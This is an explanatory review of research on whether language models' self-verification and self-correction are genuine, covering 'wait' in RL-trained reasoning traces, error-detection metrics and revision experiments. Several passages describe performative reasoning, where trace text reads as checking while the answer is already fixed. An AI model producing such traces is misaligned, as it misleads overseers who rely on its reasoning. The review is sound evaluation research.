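# Measuring whether an AI system's self-correction is genuine

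## What self-verification is and what would make a correction genuine

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text before it. It cannot delete what it has written. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) observes that when a step in a calculation is wrong, the main remedy is to write further text that corrects it. Researchers call this self-correction. Self-verification, which should come before self-correction, is the system's own assessment of whether its work is correct, made before it submits a final answer.

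Both terms matter most for reasoning models, which write out a long reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before they answer. A trace often contains a candidate answer, which is a complete answer that appears before the final one, followed by a reflection, which is text that re-examines the candidate. Reflections are full of phrases such as "wait, let me check", but these phrases don't establish that the model is checking anything. Models are usually scored on outcome benchmarks, which are test sets scored only by whether the final answer or final state is correct, so the scores don't show whether any checking took place.

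### How training on answers alone can produce "wait"

The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI made the phenomenon famous in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For one of the paper's models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the developers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a "base" model that continues text, and skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions. They used a template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. They then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL). For each question the model produced 16 attempts, a set of rules scored them, and training made the better attempts more probable. The score gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to keeping to the format, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

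The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others on the same question. An attempt with reward rᵢ receives the "advantage"

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose all 16 attempts keep to the format and 4 are correct. The advantage is then about +1.7 for each correct attempt and −0.6 for each wrong one, and every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. In a correct attempt, the word "wait" therefore gets the same credit as the multiplication the answer depended on. Training will favour "wait" if attempts that contain it tend to be correct, and the reward is the same whether the re-examination found errors or the word just happens to appear in attempts that would have succeeded anyway.

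During this training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its traces grew much longer. In a famous passage, an intermediate version working on an equation with nested square roots interrupts its algebra with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and starts to go through the steps again. DeepSeek-AI also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many as at the start of training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and rose sharply after step 8,000. The developers read this as the model learning to rethink, but they also doubled the permitted length of an attempt at about step 8,200, which makes the late jump harder to interpret. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025)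 likewise treats "wait" and "alternatively" as frequent signs that the model is reconsidering earlier text.

Within two months, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) raised doubts in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. One solution contains "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking." They also found that R1-Zero's more frequent reflections did not necessarily come with higher accuracy. GRPO may also explain the growth in length, because it divides each attempt's contribution by the attempt's length. A long wrong attempt therefore gets a weaker penalty per token than a short wrong one, which alone can make training drift towards long wrong attempts.

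*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough study of where models' use of "wait" comes from. It examines 18 runs in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to base models that did not use the word. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per thousand tokens. Where the word became common, it had usually come from training data. The open model OLMo-3 hardly used it after pretraining (0.04 per thousand tokens) but used it a hundred times as often after a later stage whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then multiplied the rate by about two and a half. In another experiment, Kou and colleagues taught a small model to write "wait", then trained it further with rewards for correct answers. The model stopped using the word, while its accuracy rose from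 41.0% to 77.6%.

These runs involve models of at most 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of R1-Zero's size, and they track a word rather than a behaviour. A model can re-examine a step without writing "wait". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) mentions a replication of R1-style training in which the model corrected itself in complex ways but never adopted the exclamatory tone. So the "aha moment" is poor evidence either way, because the vocabulary can be present before the training that supposedly created it, and any ability to self-correct can exist without that vocabulary.

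### Four abilities

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an ideal case of self-correction, in which a model makes a mistake in one calculation, recognises that something may be wrong, returns to the problem, fixes the mistake and reaches a better answer. This requires four abilities: producing an answer, detecting that it is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it.

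The detection rate (d) is the share of wrong answers that the system flags as wrong, and the false-alarm rate (f) is the share of correct answers that it flags as wrong. Among retried answers, the repair rate (R) is the share of wrong answers that become correct, and the damage rate (D) is the share of correct answers that become wrong. Final accuracy combines these four rates with the accuracy of the first attempt.

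Models that detect more of their errors don't necessarily correct more of them. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave three older models 500 of the harder problems from a set of grade-school word problems, collected the wrong solutions, and asked each model in separate prompts to judge its solution and to correct it. GPT-3.5 flagged 81.5% of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 26.8%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10.1% of its 148 and corrected 29.1%. Claude 3 Haiku presumably corrected some solutions without detecting that they were wrong. Li suggests that some of these corrections are accidental, because the model solves the problem again and happens to get it right. Solving a problem again without using any information about whether the first answer was wrong is called resampling.

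Locating the error is a separate weakness. When Li gave the models their own guesses about where the error lay, the correction rate fell to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek-Chat's rate rose, from 5 to 8 of 30 errors, although Li writes in the summary that the hints hurt every model. Repairing an error may need no special ability once its location is known. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* that a model continuing from the last correct step is doing what it did the first time, but from a better starting point.

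### Where the check takes place

A model may revise a candidate answer within a single trace, without anyone intervening before it gives its final answer. It may also revise because a user or a script sends a second prompt. Huang and colleagues, for example, ask the model a question, prompt it to review its answer and write feedback, then ask the question again with the feedback attached. Or the model may run code, search the web or read test results, and revise based on the results.

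Huang and colleagues introduced the term intrinsic self-correction for revision without outside information on correctness, such as test results, a reference answer or another model's critique. Revision inside one trace is intrinsic as long as the model uses no tools. Revision after a second prompt is intrinsic only if the prompt provides no such information. In one of their prompts, Huang and colleagues tell the model that its answer "could be either correct or incorrect", which is neutral. But revision is not intrinsic if a script uses the answer key to send the second prompt only after wrong answers. The script has then identified the errors for the model, and the model has no chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one. Less obviously, revision is also not intrinsic if the second prompt explains the task better than the original prompt did.

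Self-verification as defined above excludes checking with tools. A model that decides to run its program against a set of tests is verifying its own work, which is often sensible in practice, but it learns of any failure from the tests. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies correction with code interpreters as fair but not intrinsic. It also separates models fine-tuned for self-correction from models that are only prompted to correct themselves. Reasoning models are hard to place in this scheme because their training used many correct answers. The definition above rules out such information only while the model is working on the problem.

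### Three working tests

A correction deserves to be called genuine if it meets three conditions.

1. Discrimination: the check responds differently to wrong work and to right work.
2. Causation: the revision happens because of the check.
3. Targeting: the revision addresses the error that the check found, instead of starting afresh.

Discrimination is a comparison between d and f. A model that announces a mistake after every answer has d = 1 and f = 1, so its announcements don't help identify which answers are wrong. Li's 81.5% for GPT-3.5 is hard to assess because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, where a model that finds fault with everything would also score high. Kou and colleagues included correct work as well. They used error injection, which means placing a known error in a model's work to see whether the model notices and repairs it, and paired each faulty passage with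 an error-free version. In OLMo-3 after reinforcement learning, "wait" appeared within two sentences of 73.7% of the faulty passages and 25.4% of the error-free ones. Before reinforcement learning, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. In that model, "wait" is clearly more likely to appear near an arithmetic error, but it also appears often when nothing is wrong.

It is harder to establish that a check caused a correction, because the trace is itself model output. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, note that a trace can reveal parts of the model's process without faithfully reporting it. A model may announce an error just before a revision it would have made anyway. Testing for this requires intervening on the trace or examining the model's internal activations. In forced answering, researchers cut a trace short and ask the model for its answer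 at that point. If the model gives the corrected answer before the check begins, the check did not cause it. Researchers can also alter a written step and see whether the answer changes. A step is decorative if altering it hardly changes the answer. A probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal activations, may show that the model had settled on its answer many sentences earlier. Performative reasoning is text that reads as deliberation although the answer is already fixed internally.

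Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, propose that a targeted correction should, at minimum, not repeat the fault the model has just named. They asked eight models to write new psychological trick questions, with explicit rules against copying known ones, and then had the models explain their failures and try again. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, but 484 of the 567 new attempts that failed did so in the same category as before. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from chance. An automatic grader had told the models which questions were invalid, so the experiment tested repair but not detection. The grader was a panel of three of the eight tested models, and its verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human judges. Samanta and colleagues built a procedure for targeted correction in which the model writes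 one step at a time, names the first faulty step, and resumes from the step before it, keeping the earlier work.

All of these conditions test function, by comparing what a system does in different circumstances. Weatherhead and colleagues describe their own standard as functional too, and it doesn't require human-like processes inside the model. A smoke detector passes the discrimination test, though nobody thinks it feels worry. The conditions can therefore be applied without settling whether a model experiences doubt when it writes "wait".

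Other papers use different criteria for self-correction. *ScRPO* (2025), which presents a training method, measures it as accuracy on problems that the model previously got wrong, so a lucky second try counts in full. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) has GPT-4o read traces and label passages as "verification" or "backtracking", so the label depends on how the text reads. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) is stricter and counts a correction only if the model first declares that it has made a mistake. This requirement excluded nothing in the puzzles used there, because the model never corrected an error without declaring one. It would exclude some corrections in other settings, since Silver and colleagues report corrections that range from openly acknowledged to implicit.

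### One sum, four traces

A baker fills 12 trays with 15 rolls each and sells 147 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 33, and all four of these invented traces reach it.

| What happens | Trace |
|---|---|
| Catch and repair | 12 × 15 = 170, and 170 − 147 = 23. Let me check the product. 10 × 15 = 150 and 2 × 15 = 30, so it is 180 and not 170. Then 180 − 147 = 33. |
| Lucky second attempt | 12 × 15 = 170, and 170 − 147 = 23. Wait, let me do this again from the start. 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 147 = 33. |
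| Restated answer | 12 × 15 = 180, and 180 − 147 = 33. Wait, let me double-check. 180 − 147 = 33. Yes, 33. |
| Silent repair | 12 × 15 = 170. Of the 180 rolls the baker sold 147, so 33 are left. |

An outcome benchmark gives them all the same score. Counting the word "wait" is rather worse, because it flags the lucky attempt and the restated answer but misses both repairs.

The correction seems well targeted, since the model recomputes the product, rejects 170 and carries the new value into the subtraction. One trace can't show discrimination. Testing that would require many such sums, some with a planted 170 and some without, and a count of how often the model objects to each. To test causation, one would cut the trace just before "Let me check" and ask for an answer. If the model already answers 33, it didn't need the arithmetic that follows to get there.

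In the lucky second attempt, the model never compares 23 with 33 and never identifies the faulty product. Suppose it gets this sum right nine times in ten and the second attempt is independent of the first. Starting again then repairs 90% of wrong answers and ruins 10% of right ones (R = 0.9, D = 0.1), even though the model detects no errors. Alternatively, something about 23 may have prompted the restart. If so, the model would restart more often after wrong answers than after right ones. It would then meet the criterion for discrimination, and perhaps for causation, but still fail the one for targeting.

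The restated answer contains no error, so a competent checker should leave it alone, but an empty check would also leave it alone. The model repeats only the subtraction, which hints that the check is empty, because the same check would have confirmed 23 even if the product had been 170.

Silent repairs are hard to classify. They don't count under the strict rule that an error must be declared, but none of the three tests requires a declaration. If a model regularly continues with 180 after someone has planted 170, and leaves correct products alone, it is responding to the error somehow, and any check happens in its internal computation rather than in the trace. But the trace would read the same if the model had computed 180 all along and merely written 170, in which case it never used the wrong number and there was nothing to repair.

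## Why final accuracy cannot identify correction

A single answer can't distinguish the four baker traces, and scores over many problems may not either. Simple algebra shows that a system that catches its errors need not score higher than one that doesn't.

Suppose a system answers a set of problems, checks each answer, retries every answer it flags as wrong, and submits the rest unchanged. Let p be the accuracy of its first answers. The system loses a correct first answer only if it flags that answer (probability f) and the retry then ruins it (probability D). So a share p(1 − fD) of all problems are right at the start and still right at the end. A wrong first answer becomes correct only if the system flags it (probability d) and the retry repairs it (probability R), which adds (1 − p)dR. Together:

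final accuracy = p(1 − fD) + (1 − p)dR

An outcome benchmark reports only the left-hand side of the formula, and that one number can't determine the five unknowns on the right. The formula also understates the problem because it leaves out silent repairs.

### Three systems that score 74.8%

| System | p | d | f | R | D | Right and still right | Wrong, then right | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
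| A: detects errors | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 58.8% | 16.0% | 74.8% |
| B: re-solves everything | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 58.8% | 16.0% | 74.8% |
| C: never changes an answer | 0.748 | any | any | 0 | 0 | 74.8% | 0% | 74.8% |

On 1,000 problems, system A gets 600 right at first. It wrongly flags 30 of these as errors and changes 12 of those 30 to wrong answers. It also flags 320 of its 400 wrong answers and corrects 160 of them. It ends with 588 + 160 = 748 correct answers.

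System B can't detect errors. It solves every problem again, which in the formula amounts to flagging every answer. It loses 12 of its 600 right answers (2%) and fixes 160 of its 400 wrong ones (40%), so it also ends with 748 right answers.

System C gets 748 answers right at the first attempt. It may write pages of checking afterwards, but none of its answers change. C might flag all 252 of its errors and be unable to fix any of them, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that a system can't detect its mistakes.

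Recording the first answers as well as the final ones exposes C, but it doesn't separate A from B. Both keep 98% of their right answers and fix 40% of their wrong ones. A before-and-after table contains only three independent numbers: p and the products fD and dR. If fD is 0.02 and dR is 0.40, f can be anything from 0.02 to 1 and d anything from 0.40 to 1. The table would even fit a system that flags all its right answers and only 40% of its wrong ones, if its retries repaired every flagged error and rarely made a right answer wrong. Telling A from B requires looking at the flags. A flags 350 answers, of which 320 are wrong, while B treats all 1,000 alike.

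Many published results give less detail than this table. Huang and colleagues, for example, report that GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 word problems at first and 183 after reviewing its answers. Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that these totals are consistent with a correction rate anywhere from 0% to 100%. GPT-4 may have corrected none of its nine errors and ruined eight right answers, or corrected all nine and ruined 17.

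### How re-solving comes to look like repair

System B can fix 40% of its wrong answers and ruin only 2% of its right ones without detecting any errors. The problems it solved correctly the first time tend to be easier, so it will probably solve them again.

Suppose 580 of the 1,000 problems are easy and B always solves them. On the other 420, which are hard, B's short first attempt solves only 20. Its longer second attempt solves 40% of the hard problems, regardless of whether the first attempt was right. It therefore solves 8 of the 20 that B had right and 160 of the 400 that B had wrong. B has lost 12 right answers and gained 160, as in the table, without using its first attempt.

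*Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) reports a real example, although it involves two models. GPT-4o-mini answered 198 graduate-level science questions with 33.3% accuracy. Gemini Flash, a stronger model, then reviewed and improved the answers, and accuracy rose to 87.4%. But in the control condition, Gemini Flash answered the questions without the drafts and scored 89.9%, so the increase does not show that it corrected errors in the drafts.

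In both cases the second attempt is better than the first. If it is only equally good, accuracy stays the same, but some errors still get "corrected". For example, suppose a system has a 60% chance of solving each of 1,000 problems, and it attempts each one twice, independently. On average, 240 of its 400 wrong answers become right, so it has "corrected" 60% of its errors. But 240 of its 600 right answers become wrong, so accuracy remains at 60%.

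Real problems differ in difficulty, which changes these figures. If the system always solves half of the problems and solves each of the others one time in five, its first accuracy is again 60%. Independent re-solving now fixes only 20% of the errors and makes 13% of the right answers wrong. The number of corrections expected by chance therefore depends on the problem set, so researchers have to measure it with a control.

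The same reasoning undercuts a more promising sign of error detection, that models revise wrong answers more often than right ones. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked five models to reconsider their answers on a four-option mathematics test. Accuracy barely changed, and for four of the models the results were statistically indistinguishable from answering afresh. Yet the models revised wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, and Tao and colleagues conclude that the models clearly detect some errors.

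But blind re-solving would also produce such a gap. When second answers are fresh draws, about as many answers go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Since there are fewer wrong answers to begin with, a larger share of them changes. The ratio of the wrong answers' share to the right answers' share is at least p/(1 − p), where p is the initial accuracy. That is 3 for the weakest of the five models (75.0% correct at first) and about 18 for the strongest (94.8%). The reported range is close to the range expected without any error detection.

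### Confidence Level and Critique Score

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, gave names to the two rates that a before-and-after table does reveal. The Confidence Level (CL) is the probability that the final answer is correct given that the first one was. The Critique Score (CS) is the probability that the final answer is correct given that the first one was wrong. Then

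Acc₂ = Acc₁ × CL + (1 − Acc₁) × CS,

where Acc₁ and Acc₂ are the accuracies before and after revision. This is the earlier formula with CL = 1 − fD and CS = dR. Systems A and B both have a CL of 0.98 and a CS of 0.40.

The decomposition explains changes in accuracy that are otherwise puzzling. On GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems, Llama3-8B-Instruct improved from 71.0% to 78.1% when Yang and colleagues asked it each question again, while GPT-4 Turbo fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo kept a larger share of its right answers (96.8% against 91.7%). Its accuracy fell because it started with about 15 right answers for every wrong one and fixed only 23.9% of the wrong ones, against 44.9% for Llama.

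To compare models that start from different accuracies, Yang and colleagues also propose a Relative Self-correction Score. They assume that CS is at most Acc₁ and CL is at least Acc₁, so Acc₂ must fall between Acc₁² and 2Acc₁ − Acc₁². The score is the position of the actual Acc₂ in that range, scaled from 0 to 1. It adjusts for initial accuracy but still can't show how a system reached its final accuracy. A system that never changes an answer and one that redoes every problem independently both score 0.5. A and B both score about 0.81.

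The Confidence Level and Critique Score measure less than their names suggest. Yang and colleagues trained a small Llama model on yes/no questions, using only examples in which a wrong first answer is changed to the right one. Its Critique Score rose to 98.9% and its Confidence Level fell to 1.3%, because it had learned to reverse nearly every answer. Accuracy dropped from 58.8% to 41.5% after revision. When they added examples in which a right answer is kept, accuracy after revision rose to 74.0%. A high Critique Score therefore means little without the Confidence Level, and even together the two scores don't show how a system decides what to change.

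Wrong answers that stay wrong are also ambiguous. Yang and colleagues label these cases "stubborn", but acknowledge that the question may be too hard for the model. A model may also re-solve the problem and make the same mistake. Althoubi (2026) sampled answers to 500 mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Two independent wrong answers to the same problem agreed 50.9% of the time with the model's reasoning mode on and 37.9% with it off. An unchanged wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that the model relied on its earlier work instead of solving the problem again.

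The Critique Score can also rise because the second reply is easier to grade. A script that expects a number in a certain place may mark a correct solution as wrong, then accept the same solution when the model rewrites it with the number in that place. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes of content from changes of format and finds that format accounts for most of the apparent self-correction effect in models of up to about 12 billion parameters.

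This may matter for one of the larger published gains, in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026), where revision raises the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K by 25.5 percentage points. The model corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct ones wrong, or 19.1% of those it initially had right. These figures imply that its initial accuracy was only about 17%, although Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for an earlier Llama model of the same size. Many of the first answers may have failed because of their format or a restrictive prompt, with no faulty reasoning to detect.

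### Repeated rounds

If one round of revision helps, further rounds might help more. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turned the decomposition into a prediction by assuming that CL and CS stay the same in every round. Each round's accuracy then follows from the previous one:

Accₜ = Accₜ₋₁ × CL + (1 − Accₜ₋₁) × CS

As long as CL is larger than CS, the gap to a fixed limit shrinks by the factor CL − CS each time. The limit is

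CS / (1 − CL + CS).

For a CL of 0.98 and a CS of 0.40, the limit is 0.40/0.42, or about 95.2%. Starting from 60%, accuracy would rise to 74.8%, 83.4%, 88.4%, 91.3% and 92.9% over five rounds. At the limit, gains and losses cancel because the 2% of right answers that become wrong and the 40% of wrong answers that are corrected each make up about 1.9% of all problems. The starting accuracy does not affect the limit, so a system that began at 99% would fall toward 95.2%.

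Yang and colleagues compared such curves with five actual rounds. In each round, they asked the question again and showed the model only its latest answer. The curves fitted closely for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Its two rates hardly changed from round to round, and its accuracy converged to the same value when they set the starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%. This is the only model for which they directly checked that the rates were constant.

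System B shows that the assumption doesn't always hold. On a third attempt, B again solves all 580 easy problems and 40% of the 420 hard ones. Its accuracy stays at 74.8% however many more times it tries, 20 points below the predicted limit. But the mix of problems it answers correctly changes after the first attempt. Hard problems account for 20 of its 600 right answers on the first attempt and 168 of its 748 on the second. B loses 60% of its right answers to hard problems on the next attempt, so its CL falls from 98% to about 87%, while its CS stays at 40%.

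B's chance of solving a given problem is the same in every round after the first, so it satisfies the version of the theory that Yang and colleagues derive for single questions. They go wrong when they average over a whole dataset and treat the averages as constant. Similarly, in Reitich's experiments with arithmetic problems of varying depth, rates pooled over all the problems could fail to predict accuracy when the mix of depths changed. Separate rates for each depth predicted it better on average.

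Other measurements also show rates that drift:

- *RefineBench* (2025), which evaluates revised answers against checklists, reports how DeepSeek-R1's answers change from turn to turn. The model kept about 94% of its right answers between the first and second turns, but only about 57% between the second and third.
- Li gave models further chances to correct their wrong solutions. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round. Had each round fixed a fifth of the remaining errors and preserved earlier repairs, the figure would have reached 49% after three. GPT-3.5 and Claude continued to improve through the third round, to 68% and 61%.
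- In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), Qwen3-8B reached its best average accuracy after two rounds and then declined slightly, whereas constant rates with CL above CS predict a steady approach to the limit. The smaller Qwen3-4B kept improving through all three rounds.

A system that detects errors well may repair the easy ones early and be left with those it can't detect or can't fix, so these declines don't show that the models failed to detect errors in the first round. Extrapolating from one round is risky for both A and B.

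### What outcome scores can support

Outcome scores remain the right measure of usefulness, and a model can't raise its score just by writing "wait" more often. Someone who only needs correct answers has little reason to prefer A to B, except that A retries 350 problems and B retries all 1,000. The distinction matters when someone wants to rely on the check itself. Of the 650 answers that A doesn't flag, 570 (88%) are right, so a person could accept the unflagged answers and review the rest. B retries every problem, so a person can't sort its answers this way.

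Gains in accuracy can also provide evidence about the mechanism if researchers compare them with a control that gets as many attempts as the revising system but no access to the earlier work. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this comparison on 378 programming tasks, with up to eight retries after a program failed its tests. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the tasks without retries, 68.8% when it retried after seeing its failed program and the test results, and 74.9% when it retried with only the original task.

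Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, because models that saw their failed program often wrote nearly the same one again. The methods did not differ significantly at 7 billion parameters. The experiment examines only repair, not whether models can detect their own errors, because the tests had already identified the failures. It still shows that the 12.2 points are not evidence of skilled repair.

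When revision beats the control, something other than an extra attempt must have helped, but not necessarily error detection. Ning and colleagues also tested competitive programming, where they gave the reviewing model an empty program stub instead of a draft. Accuracy was 25.9 points higher than with direct solving for one pair of models and 42.9 points higher for the other. The stub contained no solution in which to find errors, so the gain must have come from the form of the task.

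Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) offer some of the better evidence for revision in *Refining Over Resampling*. They had models write eight solutions to each mathematics problem and take each solution through four rounds of critique and correction, then chose the final answer by majority vote. This beat a majority vote over eight unrevised solutions in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. The main comparison matches the number of solutions but not the computation, since the full procedure makes 104 model calls and the plain vote makes eight.

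Qwen2.5-1.5B gained the most, rising from 29.4% to 58.0% on 500 problems. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique and let the model revise its solution directly, it still reached 55.6%. So only 2.4 of the 28.6 points depended on first writing down what was wrong. The model may have detected errors while revising, or the extra rounds may have given it more chances to solve the problem. The accuracy figures fit both explanations.

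## Asking a model to revise its answer

In the simplest experiment on self-correction, a model answers a question, is asked to review its answer, and answers again. Early results looked encouraging, but Huang and colleagues argued in 2023 that they were misleading. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) recounts that critics found some of the reported gains depended on giving the procedure oracle labels, which mark whether an answer is correct.

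A script that has such a label can stop as soon as the answer matches the reference. In the notation above, this sets d to 1 and f to 0, and final accuracy becomes p + (1 − p)R, which cannot be lower than p. Even random guessing then looks like self-correction. A model that guesses on four-option questions would rise from 25% to about 58% accuracy if a script let it guess again, up to twice, whenever it was wrong.

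Huang and colleagues found that models frequently failed to improve on reasoning tasks without the labels. GPT-4, for example, scored lower on word problems after review, as described above. *The Calibration Floor* calls their result one of the most cited negative findings in the field.

### When a second look helps

Later experiments suggest that the outcome depends on the task. Stav and colleagues tested five models without outside feedback, and all five improved most clearly on satisfiability (SAT) problems, which involve finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Solving these problems can be very hard, but checking a proposed answer only requires going through the formula clause by clause. Revision raised Mistral Large's SAT score from 34.6% to 65.0%.

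The table shows the share of right answers each model kept and the share of wrong answers it fixed, calculated from the outcomes Stav and colleagues report. It compares results on SAT with results on multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge.

| Model | SAT: right answers kept | SAT: wrong answers fixed | HLE: right answers kept | HLE: wrong answers fixed |
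|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 94% | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 74% | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 99% | 68% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 99% | 58% | 48% | 19% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 100% | 100% | 73% | 16% |

Accuracy rose on both SAT and HLE. On SAT, the models kept nearly all their right answers, as a competent checker would. On HLE, DeepSeek's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20.0%, even though it changed almost two thirds of its right answers to wrong ones. When 86.5% of first answers are wrong, a model has few right answers to lose by changing them, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that it can tell right answers from wrong ones.

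Stav and colleagues also had two language models rate the sub-tasks of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, for how easily an answer can be checked. Sub-tasks rated easier to check tended to show larger gains (rank correlation 0.65). The experiment did not compare revision with a fresh second attempt, so trying again could explain some of the improvement, even on SAT.

Checking is harder in materials science, where it can take nearly as much knowledge as solving the problem. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 1,025 text-only problems from college textbooks. Each model answered, looked for mistakes in its answer, and revised it. The revisions made 342 answers worse and 233 better, a net loss of 2.1 percentage points in accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 did worst. Llama-4-Maverick was the only model that scored higher with self-correction than without it,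 and the gain was slight.

The models started with about 67% of answers right, so they lost roughly 10% of their right answers and fixed 14% of their wrong ones. Equally good fresh attempts would on average gain as many right answers as they lost, so this review did worse than solving the problems again. In 69.6% of the harmful revisions, the model criticised a correct answer and then changed it, perhaps because it had been asked to look for problems. The successful revisions mostly corrected formulas, calculations or concepts, so some of the criticism was apparently sound.

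### The accuracy-correction paradox

In January 2026, Li reported that a stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors than two weaker ones. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94.0% of the 500 word problems at the first attempt but corrected only 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66.4% and corrected 26.8% of its errors, while Claude 3 Haiku solved 70.4% and corrected 29.1%. Li calls this the accuracy-correction paradox.

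Li showed each model the question and its earlier solution, and asked it to check every step and correct any errors. Li did this only for wrong solutions, so the experiment measures whether models fix wrong solutions, but not whether they spoil correct ones. The correction is also not intrinsic, because the solutions were selected using knowledge of which ones were wrong.

The difference between the models is also uncertain. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the other two models' rates. Three more corrections would have put DeepSeek level with GPT-3.5.

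Even if the difference is real, stronger models may not be worse at correction, because each model was correcting a different set of errors. Suppose 30 of the 500 problems are hard, and the strong model fails only those, then corrects five. The weak model fails the same 30 and 138 easier ones, then corrects three of the hard problems and 42 of the easier ones, or 45 of 168. These invented numbers reproduce the observed correction rates of 16.7% for the strong model and 26.8% for the weak one, even though the strong model corrects more of the problems that both got wrong.

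Li's own explanation, the "error depth hypothesis", is similar. The hypothesis is that strong models make fewer errors, but that these come from misunderstanding the problem or reasoning badly, which is harder to fix than a slip in arithmetic. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's labelled errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models labelled their own errors, and DeepSeek's percentages (44, 33 and 22) do not give whole numbers out of 30, so some errors apparently went unlabelled. Claude fits the hypothesis less well, since it had a smaller share of calculation errors (37%) than GPT-3.5 but corrected slightly more of its errors.

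The results from Stav and colleagues do not show a general paradox either. On SAT, Gemini Pro had the highest initial accuracy and fixed all of its few errors, while Mistral had the lowest and fixed half. On BBEH's open-ended questions, the pattern was closer to Li's, with Gemini Pro fixing about 9% of its errors and the other models fixing 14% to 24%. A fair comparison would give every model the same wrong solutions, along with correct ones.

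Claude detected only 10.1% of its errors, so at least 28 of its 43 corrections were to solutions it had not flagged. Li suggests that Claude may have succeeded by chance on the second try. Another possible explanation is that Claude noticed the errors only when the second prompt told it to check each step. A plain retry would have helped to separate these explanations, but Li did not include one.

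### Format repair

Some published gains are much larger. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven sets of questions. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and rewrites its own answer, raised average accuracy from 18.6% to 40.7% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 86.5% to 91.7% on GSM8K. Reflexion, another method, lowered the GSM8K score by 18.8 points when the models had no external tools.

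On GSM8K, asking the models to reason step by step in their first answer gave 92.0%, slightly more than Self-Refine, without any revision. The same prompting lowered the score on GPQA. But the GPQA baseline is odd, because guessing on four-option questions would give 25%. Something other than a lack of knowledge probably lowered the first-answer scores. The scoring program may have been unable to read some answers, although Tie and colleagues used human and model judges for ambiguous responses.

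*The Calibration Floor* reports tests in which a model sometimes ran out of permitted length before writing its answer, or copied the placeholder from the instructions instead of filling it in. The review step then gave the model another chance to write an answer that the scoring program could read.

To tell such repairs from changes of content, the paper asks whether the program could read the answer before and after revision:

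change in accuracy = content change + format recovery − format loss

Content change covers only pairs where both answers are readable. Format recovery is the share of all questions where an unreadable answer becomes readable and correct. Format loss is the share where a correct answer becomes unreadable.

Asking Qwen3.5-9B to revise its answers raised its score by 14.5 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The scoring program had been unable to read about a fifth of the first answers, and 13.8 of the points came from revisions that put answers into a format it could read. The remaining 0.7 points came from changes to the content of the answers.

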